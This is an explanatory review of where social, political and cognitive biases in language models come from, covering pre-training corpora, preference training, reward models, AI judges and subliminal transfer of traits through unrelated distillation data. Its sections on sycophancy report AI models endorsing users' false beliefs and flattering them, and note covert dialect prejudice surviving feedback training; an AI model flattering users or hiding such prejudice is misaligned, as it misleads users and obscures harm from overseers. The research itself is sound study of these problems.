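They tested only two-class image tasks and left language models to future work. A language model might learn in a similar way. An occupation is a single obvious word, while other clues to a person's gender can be scattered across a page, so a small or partly trained model might rely too heavily on the occupation.

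### Measuring associations in text

To show that a model's stereotypes come from its text, researchers need to measure how strongly the text associates two words. Raw counts are misleading because common words appear near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words $u$ and $v$ appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}.$$

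If the words are independent, the PMI is 0. Each additional point means that they appear together twice as often.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, applied this measure to pairs of sentences that differ in one description. One example claims that Italy is full of lazy people, and its counterpart replaces "lazy" with "diligent". Suppose a corpus of 100 million words contains "Italy" 10,000 times, "lazy" 2,000 times and "diligent" 1,000 times. "Lazy" appears within 40 words of "Italy" on 40 occasions, and "diligent" on 5. Dividing each count by the size of the corpus gives

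$$\text{PMI}(\text{Italy}, \text{lazy}) = \log_2 \frac{40 \times 10^8}{10^4 \times 2000} = \log_2 200 \approx 7.6,$$

$$\text{PMI}(\text{Italy}, \text{diligent}) = \log_2 \frac{5 \times 10^8}{10^4 \times 1000} = \log_2 50 \approx 5.6.$$

The difference is 2, so the text associates Italy with "lazy" four times as strongly as with "diligent". The raw counts would have suggested eight times, but "lazy" is twice as common to begin with. (Both values are far above 0 because a window of 80 words gives any two words many chances to meet. Chance alone would produce about 6.3, but this cancels out in the difference.)

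### When the bias appears

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. About half came from ten versions of Pythia 410M, a small model with 410 million parameters. Others came from OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, which the team followed from the start of pre-training to the end of fine-tuning.

The bias score comes from two established sets of sentence pairs, a revised version of CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and part of StereoSet (2,106 pairs). The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart, after adjusting for length. In this sense, a model can have a "preference" without having an opinion. A score of 50% means that the model favours the stereotyped sentence as often as its counterpart.

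In the 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared almost immediately. Its CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% before training to 54.9% after 10,000 steps, about half a percent of the way through pre-training. It reached 58.1% after 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of the way, and ended at 59.7%. The model's ability to predict the last word of a passage also improved fastest at the beginning, but it kept improving after the bias had levelled off.

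Fine-tuning barely changed the total, which was still 59.7% in the finished assistant, but some categories shifted. The score for race fell from 60.0% in the finished base model to 56.3% in the assistant, and the score for nationality rose from 53.2% to 57.9%.

The change in a model's score during pre-training is more informative than the score's distance from 50%. Before any training, OLMo 2 1B scored 20.7% on the pairs about religion. A model with random weights can't have learned anything about religion, so this score must come from accidental features of the sentences, such as the lengths of the words. Pre-training raised the score to 43.2%, a shift of more than 22 points towards religious stereotypes, even though a score below 50% looks like a lean against them.

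Yahia and colleagues then tested whether the bias in OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B matched the models' training text. For each pair, they compared the difference in PMI, calculated from a sample of that text, with the model's lean, controlling for sentence length and word frequency. There was no positive correlation before training. By step 2,000 there was a statistically significant one for both models and both sets of sentences, and in OLMo it then stayed fairly stable, even through fine-tuning. The correlation was also positive for most types of bias.

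This suggests that a model learns stereotypes the same way it learns other word associations. It doesn't prove that co-occurrence causes the bias, since a stereotyped sentence may sound more natural for reasons that also affect how often its words appear together. The experiment on partisan news and Reddit posts is stronger evidence of causation because Feng and colleagues changed the training text themselves.

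### Random seeds and data recipes

A random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training text. Across the ten versions of Pythia 410M, which differ only in their seeds, the final CrowS-Pairs score ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% and the StereoSet score from 56.6% to 59.5%. But the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. Yahia and colleagues take this as a sign that overall scores can hide large differences in particular biases.

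But only 72 pairs concern physical appearance, so the 19 points amount to 14 pairs. If each model had chosen at random on every pair, with a 57% chance of picking the stereotype (the average score), the standard deviation between models would be about 5.8 points, almost exactly the observed 5.9. The models may therefore differ only on pairs that were nearly tied, rather than in how they generally treat people's appearance. The smallest category had 11 pairs, and its scores ranged over 27 points, or three pairs.

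The results show that developers can't reduce bias by picking a favorable random seed. The seed that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the ranking of the seeds kept changing during training.

To test the effect of the training text, Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Each model had a different data recipe, meaning the choice or mixture of sources and filters. All 25 scored above 50% on both sets of sentences. The table shows some of the results. DCLM and Falcon+CC are large collections of web text.

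| Training text | CrowS-Pairs (%) | StereoSet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma only | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| 25% DCLM, 75% Dolma | 57.7 | 61.8 |
| 50% DCLM, 50% Dolma | 58.6 | 61.4 |
| 75% DCLM, 25% Dolma | 58.6 | 63.5 |
| DCLM only | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| DCLM, top 10% by quality | 57.3 | 62.9 |
| DCLM, top 3% by educational value | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| Falcon+CC | 56.1 | 61.7 |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by quality | 59.8 | 63.7 |

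On StereoSet, the mixture of the two corpora with 75% DCLM scored higher than either corpus alone. Yahia and colleagues conclude that the score doesn't consistently rise or fall as the proportion of DCLM changes. On CrowS-Pairs, however, the score rose with every increase in DCLM. Each score has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the irregular pattern on StereoSet could be noise.

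The results for quality filtering are similarly uncertain. Keeping the top 10% of documents by quality raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.9 for DCLM. The same filter raised the StereoSet score for both. With only one model per recipe, these changes are hard to distinguish from the effect of the random seed, which alone moved the CrowS-Pairs score by up to four points in the smaller Pythia models.

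Removing individual sources had mixed effects too. Without Reddit, gender scores moved closer to 50% on both sets of sentences, but race scores moved in opposite directions.

The educational filter was more promising. Its strictest version lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by about seven points, more than the seeds did. Three looser versions lowered it by between half a point and four points. On StereoSet, all four versions reduced bias, but none by much more than two points.

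### Tracing a bias inside the model

Yahia and colleagues also investigated where in the model a stereotype has its effect, and whether fine-tuning changes this. They used causal tracing, which damages the information about a group and then repairs one part of the model's internal state at a time. A model processes text in successive layers, and each layer produces a new internal state for every word. The method has three steps:

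1. In the clean run, the model reads both sentences of a pair, and the researchers record its internal state at every word and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the group, such as "Italy". This makes it harder for the model to use the identity of the group.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean state at one word and one layer. If much of the model's lean returns, that state carries information that contributes to the bias.

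They measure the lean in each run as the average log-probability of the stereotyped sentences minus that of their counterparts, adjusted for length. They call this the log-probability difference, or LPD. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is the proportion of the lost lean that the restored state brings back:

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{\text{LPD}_{\text{restored}} - \text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LPD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

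An NIE of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means none. For gender in the base version of OLMo 2 1B, the LPD was 0.241 in the clean run and about 0.145 in the corrupted run. Restoring the group word's state at the first layer gave an NIE of 0.70, which corresponds to an LPD of about 0.212.

In the corrupted run, about 60% of the lean towards gender stereotypes remained after the researchers scrambled the word for the group. The noise may have left some information about the group intact. But part of the lean probably has nothing to do with gender, and could arise because the stereotyped sentences contain more common words, for example. The sentence tests would then overstate how stereotyped the model is.

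The researchers repeated the tracing on the base and fine-tuned versions of three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Fine-tuning changed the NIE little, by at most 0.17 at any word position and layer they compared. The size of the lean changed modestly and not always in the same direction. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo and 10% in Qwen and fell by 9% in Llama, though the fall was within the margin of error.

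They then swapped internal states between versions, inserting a clean state from the base model into the corrupted run of the fine-tuned model, and the reverse. If fine-tuning had changed how the model represents the group, the borrowed state should have restored less of the lean than the model's own. At the group word in the first layer, the NIE never differed by more than 0.024 between the borrowed state and the model's own.

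Yahia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves the representations behind the bias. This is true of the models they traced, but those models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and fine-tuning had barely changed their weights. The typical similarity between the base and fine-tuned weights was 0.9999 for Qwen and 0.987 for Llama, where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction. Models this similar should be able to exchange states in their first layer. But fine-tuning turned Qwen's base model into an assistant without changing its weights much, so similar weights are weak evidence of similar answers.

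### Whether debiasing has to happen in pre-training

Yahia and colleagues conclude from these results that effective debiasing requires changes to pre-training and can't rely on fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues similarly argue against fixing problems after training. When the image generator DALL-E 2 depicted chief executives mostly as white men, OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more diverse, but the model was no less biased. Researchers have also weakened the safety training of language models by fine-tuning them further on harmless data. If fine-tuning only hides a bias, similar fine-tuning could bring it back.

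However, a bias that a model acquires in pre-training may still be removable later. Yahia and colleagues studied fine-tuning meant to produce capable assistants and did not test any designed to reduce stereotypes. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, which fine-tunes a model on extra text with the gendered words swapped. In GPT-2, this made the probabilities of male and female words more even. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and balancing about 200 gendered words is not the same as removing a stereotype, but the result shows that fine-tuning can also change a model's probabilities.

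The early plateau doesn't show that the bias is permanent either. If the text contains the same associations throughout pre-training, a bias learned early would persist even if different text could change it. Biderman and colleagues note that text has more influence on a model later in training, and they suggest rebalancing the data if a bias starts to emerge. To test whether this works, researchers would have to change the text partway through training, which Yahia and colleagues did not do.

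Yahia and colleagues' tests also compare the probabilities of ready-made sentences, whereas users read answers that the model writes. They tried a question-answering test, but the smaller models tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question, which made the bias scores unreliable. Answers can change even when sentence probabilities do not. Fine-tuning greatly increased women's share of the texts in the Dolma study. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) also reports more female characters after fine-tuning, although the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted. The largest model Yahia and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to much larger commercial models with more extensive fine-tuning.

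Even if pre-training is the best time to act, the 25 data recipes don't give developers a dependable method. Only the strictest educational filter reduced a score by clearly more than a change of random seed might, and only on one of the two sets of sentences. But Deas and colleagues found almost no African American English in the educational corpus FineWeb-Edu, so such a filter may reduce stereotypes partly by removing text written by the people being stereotyped.

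## What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning uses far less text than pre-training, but all of it concerns how an assistant should answer. Bias can enter through the example answers, the people who judge answers, or the reward model trained on their judgements. It can also enter through the written rules and AI judges that developers use in place of people.

### Example answers

The example answers used in fine-tuning can set a model's views on immigration or abortion, even though developers usually choose them without considering those views. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models on two popular collections: WildChat, which consists of real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which was mostly written by a language model. The researchers then asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify the answers as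 supportive, neutral or opposed.

Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca instead raised that probability by only 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15. Both shifts match the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides, and models trained on its conversations probably learned to do the same.

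WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways besides their opinions. For a cleaner test, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took US survey questions on which two groups give different majority answers, such as Democrats and Republicans. They fine-tuned base models on 11 mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. If a model's answers then match the first group's majority on $n_1$ questions and the second group's on $n_2$, its agreement score is

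$$\frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

A model that copied an 80–20 mixture would score 0.8. All the models scored further from 0.5 than copying their mixture would produce, so they amplified the imbalance. Prediction alone should reproduce the imbalance without amplifying it. The amplification remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities instead of their top answers, but it largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The models also leaned towards the majority group on questions that the training data didn't cover, though less strongly.

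Example answers can pass on much narrower habits too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that two researchers traced a stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's fine-tuning data.

### The people who judge answers

The judges in preference training could favour answers that match their own opinions. Early surveys of models seemed to fit this. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and others compared models' answers with US opinion polls. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated Americans than its base models did. But comparing finished models can't show how much of the shift came from the judges and how much from the example answers.

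Bhatia and colleagues isolated the effect of preference training by measuring the same models before and after it. They report that training on two widely used preference datasets changed the models' stances little. This slightly understates the change, since one training method made answers about climate change 27 points more supportive. On abortion and immigration, though, no method changed any stance by more than 18 points.

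This is probably because the two answers in a pair usually take the same position and differ in tone or length. A judge with strong views on immigration can't express them by choosing between two neutral answers. Preference training had much more effect when the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was always the preferred one. Another, PPO, still changed almost nothing, because its settings kept the model close to its starting point.

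Judges also share preferences that have little to do with politics. According to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they tend to prefer answers to which a base model already assigns a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This tendency, called typicality bias, could make common descriptions of a group more common, even if no judge is prejudiced against that group.

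### How preference training reweights a model

A reward model turns these choices into scores. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If judges prefer $A$ 80% of the time, its reward is higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. If they are indifferent, the rewards are equal.

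Preference training then raises the probability of high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, the result for a request $x$ and an answer $y$ is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before preference training, which has usually already been instruction-tuned. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same result without a separate reward model.

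Suppose the starting model writes "he" in 80% of its stories about engineers and "she" in 20%. If the judges don't care, both versions get the same reward, the exponentials cancel, and the split stays at 80–20. An even split requires the scaled reward $\beta r$ to be higher for "she" by $\ln 4$, because $0.2 \times e^{\ln 4} = 0.8$. With $\beta = 1$, judges would have to prefer the story about a woman 80% of the time, all else being equal. With a larger $\beta$, a much milder preference is enough:

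| How often judges prefer "she" | Share of "she" with $\beta = 1$ | Share of "she" with $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 65% |
| 80% | 50% | 99.6% |

Impartial judges leave the model's existing skew in place rather than correcting it, while judges with a slight preference can shift it a long way in either direction. In the extreme case, the less popular answer almost disappears, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls "preference collapse".

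Typicality bias fits into the same formula. If the reward includes a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ for familiar answers, fine-tuning raises the starting probability to the power $1 + \alpha\beta$. With $\alpha\beta = 0.5$, odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{1.5} = 8$ to 1, and the probability of "he" rises from 80% to 89%. Lowering the sampling temperature to about 0.67 would have the same effect, but fine-tuning builds the change into the model.

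Real training only approximates the formula, but Liu and colleagues found the pattern it predicts. They started with models that already leaned towards one party and trained them further on evenly mixed data. A second round of training on example answers brought the models back to roughly equal agreement with both parties. DPO on an even mixture left them close to where they began, and correcting a strong lean took a clear majority of answers from the other side. Some training sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, couldn't restore the balance with any mixture. This is probably because GRPO learns by comparing answers that the model itself produces, and there is little to compare if the model almost always gives the same answer.

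### Why assistants learn to agree with users

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong, which can leave users more confident in their mistakes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the reweighting formula to work out when preference training makes it worse. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with a reward model.)

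Take a message that contains a false belief, and let $p$ be the probability that the starting model endorses it. For small $\beta$, preference training changes that probability by about

$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar{r}_{\text{agree}} - \bar{r}_{\text{correct}}),$$

where the last bracket is the difference in average reward between answers that agree and answers that correct the user. Sycophancy grows if agreement earns more on average. It grows most when the model is unsure. If every agreeing answer has a scaled reward one point higher than every correction, a model that endorsed the belief 30% of the time will endorse it 54% of the time. A model that endorsed it 1% of the time will reach only 2.7%.

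Judges seem to reward agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and others analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. This held after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons a judge might prefer agreement to correction. The judge might find agreement kinder or more supportive without sharing the mistaken belief, or might share the belief and mark the correction as an error. If the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the message also judges the answers. They leave this as a conjecture, but one incident fits it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on thumbs-up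 and thumbs-down ratings from users, who were rating answers to their own messages.

A simple majority for agreement isn't enough to produce the effect, because rewards depend on log-odds. Suppose judges compare one agreeing answer with ten equally likely corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine of them, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually clear. The average log-odds are

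$$\frac{9 \ln(0.6/0.4) + \ln(0.01/0.99)}{10} \approx -0.09,$$

so the corrections earn slightly more on average. A few excellent corrections in the preference data could therefore outweigh many lukewarm votes for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to each. They generated 64 answers per question that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. Preference training can therefore increase sycophancy on some questions while reducing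 it on others.

The same analysis suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing, though they didn't train a model with it. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult when an answer agrees through its tone or choice of facts.

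### What reward models inherit

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to output scores, so it starts with that model's leanings and isn't a neutral record of its judges' choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma 2.

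The researchers took questions that call for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and recorded the score that each reward model gave to every word on a list. The list came from psychologists, who distinguish agency words, about individual goals ("freedom", "success"), from communion words, about relationships ("love", "family"). Across 27 positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 questions about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect each model's values.

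The difference was moderate (about 0.4 standard deviations) and only relative, because both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. On average, the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The ten reward models came from different developers, who used different data and methods. To find the source of the split, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models underneath. The instruction-tuned versions of a small Gemma and a small Llama differed in the same direction in the probabilities they gave to these words, and so did the versions that had only had pre-training. Then they used the reweighting formula in reverse. For any two models, one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second. Apart from scaling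 and a constant, it is

$$\log \pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x).$$

They calculated this for 21 pairs of instruction-tuned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, after giving less weight to words that neither model would ever use. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. The split therefore begins in pre-training, although the analysis can't show which text caused it.

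Finally, they trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed roughly constant. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another source, more data reduced the gap further, but it took about 100,000 pairs to largely eliminate it.

Two other comparisons suggest that 100,000 pairs isn't a general threshold. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma ones, and a clear gap remained after training on 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but they were trained with a method designed to preserve the original model's abilities, which might also preserve its leanings.

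One-word answers are very different from ordinary conversation, and Christian and colleagues didn't use their reward models to train an assistant. But if the effect carries over to assistants in ordinary conversation, a leaning from pre-training can enter the reweighting formula twice, through the starting probabilities and through the reward. Keeping the assistant close to its starting model helps preserve the leaning in the starting probabilities, and nothing in the formula corrects the leaning in the reward.

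### Lists, length and jargon

Reward models also pick up biases from the preference data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features that assistants are known for: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrite the results to remove it, so that both answers in a pair were model rewrites. Four reward models and three AI judges then chose between the two answers. For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 pairs.

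The preference models chose the answer with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. These figures alone don't establish a bias in the reward models, because people have preferences about format too. Measured against human judgement, lists were the smallest problem: people liked them about as much as the reward models did. The reward models went most wrong on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. Across all five features, they disagreed on 39.4%. (Most of the judges were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain, so other readers might set a different standard.)

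Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had preferred it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have strengthened this weak tendency. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Jargon may have looked like a sign of quality because it accompanied good answers in the training data, even if no judge liked it for its own sake.

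To test whether different data would fix this, the researchers added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature. The reward models' disagreement with people then fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For flattery, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models already favoured flattering answers less often than people did and the extra training widened that gap. This is an error if the aim is to predict what people prefer, but perhaps an improvement if the aim is honest advice.

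### Written rules and AI judges

A developer can write down what a good answer looks like and have a language model apply the rules, instead of asking people which answer is better. Anthropic introduced a version of this method, called constitutional AI, in 2022. Written rules make the standard public, so outsiders can at least argue with it. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach because it could avoid people's preference for answers that agree with them.

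In a study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are no longer current. An explicit rule against flattery might lower the figure, but replacing human judges with a model isn't enough to remove the preference for flattery.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lists other biases that earlier research found in AI judges, including preferences for answers in a certain position, for longer answers and for the judge's own writing. The preference for its own writing may really be a preference for text the judge can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Judges also favour models related to them by training data or ancestry. A developer who uses a model to judge its successor's answers could therefore pass on the older model's style and any associations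 that come with it.

### Leanings that pass through unrelated data

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher" model. Developers can filter out examples with obvious bias, but this may not be enough. In 2025 Alex Cloud and others showed that a teacher can pass on a preference through data unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that wasn't in the right format and trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. Asked for its favourite animal, this student often named the teacher's, while a control student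 trained on an ordinary model's numbers did so less often.

The method also worked with politicians. A Qwen student whose teacher had been told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the effect varied widely. Students chose a few animals less often after training, chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, and a model from the French company Mistral showed almost no effect.

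A rough explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. Training adjusts the student's weights to reproduce those numbers, and when the student is a copy of the same model, the adjustment that does this best also tends to reproduce the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation. Adding a trait's internal direction to a model helped it predict text from a teacher with that trait, but the benefit was less reliable when the direction came from a different model.

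Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In their experiments, transfer was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on the standing instructions. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when its instructions were the same as in training, but in 12.9% when they were blank, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

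Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained a whole model, though a very small one (160 million parameters). The teacher and student did not need to share starting weights, training text or architecture, but sharing them helped a great deal. When both came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those students. When the starting weights and the order of the training text both differed, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

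These experiments mostly use artificial obsessions and meaningless numbers, but Liu and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice. They trained teacher models on one group's survey answers about politics, religion or education, then had them answer 5,000 questions from standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge or common sense. Student models trained only on those test answers moved towards their teacher's leaning in every combination tested, including when the student came from a different model family. The teachers' leanings were deliberate and often strong, so milder ones might not transfer as reliably.

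Filtering such data for political content wouldn't help, because it contains none. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher model's preferences also passed to the student through faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences, even when the sentences contradicted those preferences. A developer who uses model-written data would therefore have to test the student's opinions directly, even if the student had trained only on its teacher's arithmetic.

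## Which training stage a bias comes from

A finished assistant's bias could come from pre-training, fine-tuning or both. To attribute it to a stage, researchers change that stage, keep everything else the same and check whether the bias changes. This is fairly easy for fine-tuning, because a team can fine-tune one base model many times. Training a new base model costs far more, so researchers usually compare existing ones, which differ in their design as well as their training text.

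### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, varied both pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 (mostly conversations) and Flan (over 1,000 kinds of language task). They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which gave them twelve models, and measured 32 cognitive biases in each model.

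A bias score compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. To test anchoring, for example, the researchers asked the model how much of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning a figure of 74%. The score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction expected from the bias.

With 32 scores, each model has a position in a 32-dimensional space. If pre-training determines the biases, models with the same base should be close together, and if the instruction data determines them, models with the same data should be. The silhouette score measures this. For model $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance from the other models in its group and $b_i$ its average distance from the models in the other group. Its score is

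$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. It approaches 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and is near 0 if they overlap. Itzhak and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a separate score for each of 6,000 test scenarios.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, 6,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
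| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Random groups | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The base model therefore matters more than the choice of instruction data, but both groupings are weak. A score of 0.104 means a model is only about 10% closer to models with the same base than to the others. A clustering algorithm free to choose any two groups did no better. The instruction data also had a detectable effect, since its score on the 6,000 scenarios was higher than chance would be likely to produce.

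Noise probably accounts for some of the weakness. When the researchers repeated the original fine-tuning of OLMo and T5 as closely as their resources allowed, the average scores across three seeds correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original assistants. They used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and only a fraction of the Flan data. However, grouping by base model also worked better in a set of Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned in full.

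In T5 and OLMo, pretraining and fine-tuning both contributed to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Neither base model showed much bias on one measure, but after the original fine-tuning T5's score went from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most T5 models still had positive scores and most OLMo models still had negative ones, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the base model.

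To explain this, Itzhak and colleagues propose that pre-training creates a latent bias, which fine-tuning then brings out. Another possible explanation is that the base models often failed to answer the question, which would pull their scores towards zero whatever they had learned. In either case, the experiment compares two ordinary instruction datasets, so it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning can change a bias when the data pushes in one direction, as Liu and colleagues' one-sided survey answers did.

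### Prejudice against a dialect

Some biases seem to survive fine-tuning without appearing in answers to direct questions. The best-known evidence comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They adapted a sociolinguistics experiment in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave language models tweets in African American English and in Standard American English, in prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability the models assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

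When the tweets come in pairs with the same meaning, the association between an adjective $x$ and African American English is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid a_i)}{p(x \mid s_i)},$$

where $a_i$ is a tweet in African American English and $s_i$ is its standard equivalent. If "lazy" were always twice as likely after the African American English version, $q$ would be $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Hofmann and colleagues call a stereotype covert if dialect alone triggers it and overt if it appears when the prompt names the group.

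They then compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They took the five adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans and averaged people's ratings of those adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The overt average rose from −0.22 to 1.05, with words such as "brilliant" replacing words such as "aggressive". The covert average did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03).

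Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide racism without removing it. They suggest this happens because developers recognise open racism, and so filter it out and train against it, but overlook prejudice about dialect. However, OpenAI changed more than the human feedback between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that stage.

The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. Across the models, conviction was more likely than acquittal for 68.7% of defendants whose statements were in African American English, compared with 62.1% for Standard American English. The statement was the only evidence, so this tests association and doesn't simulate a court.

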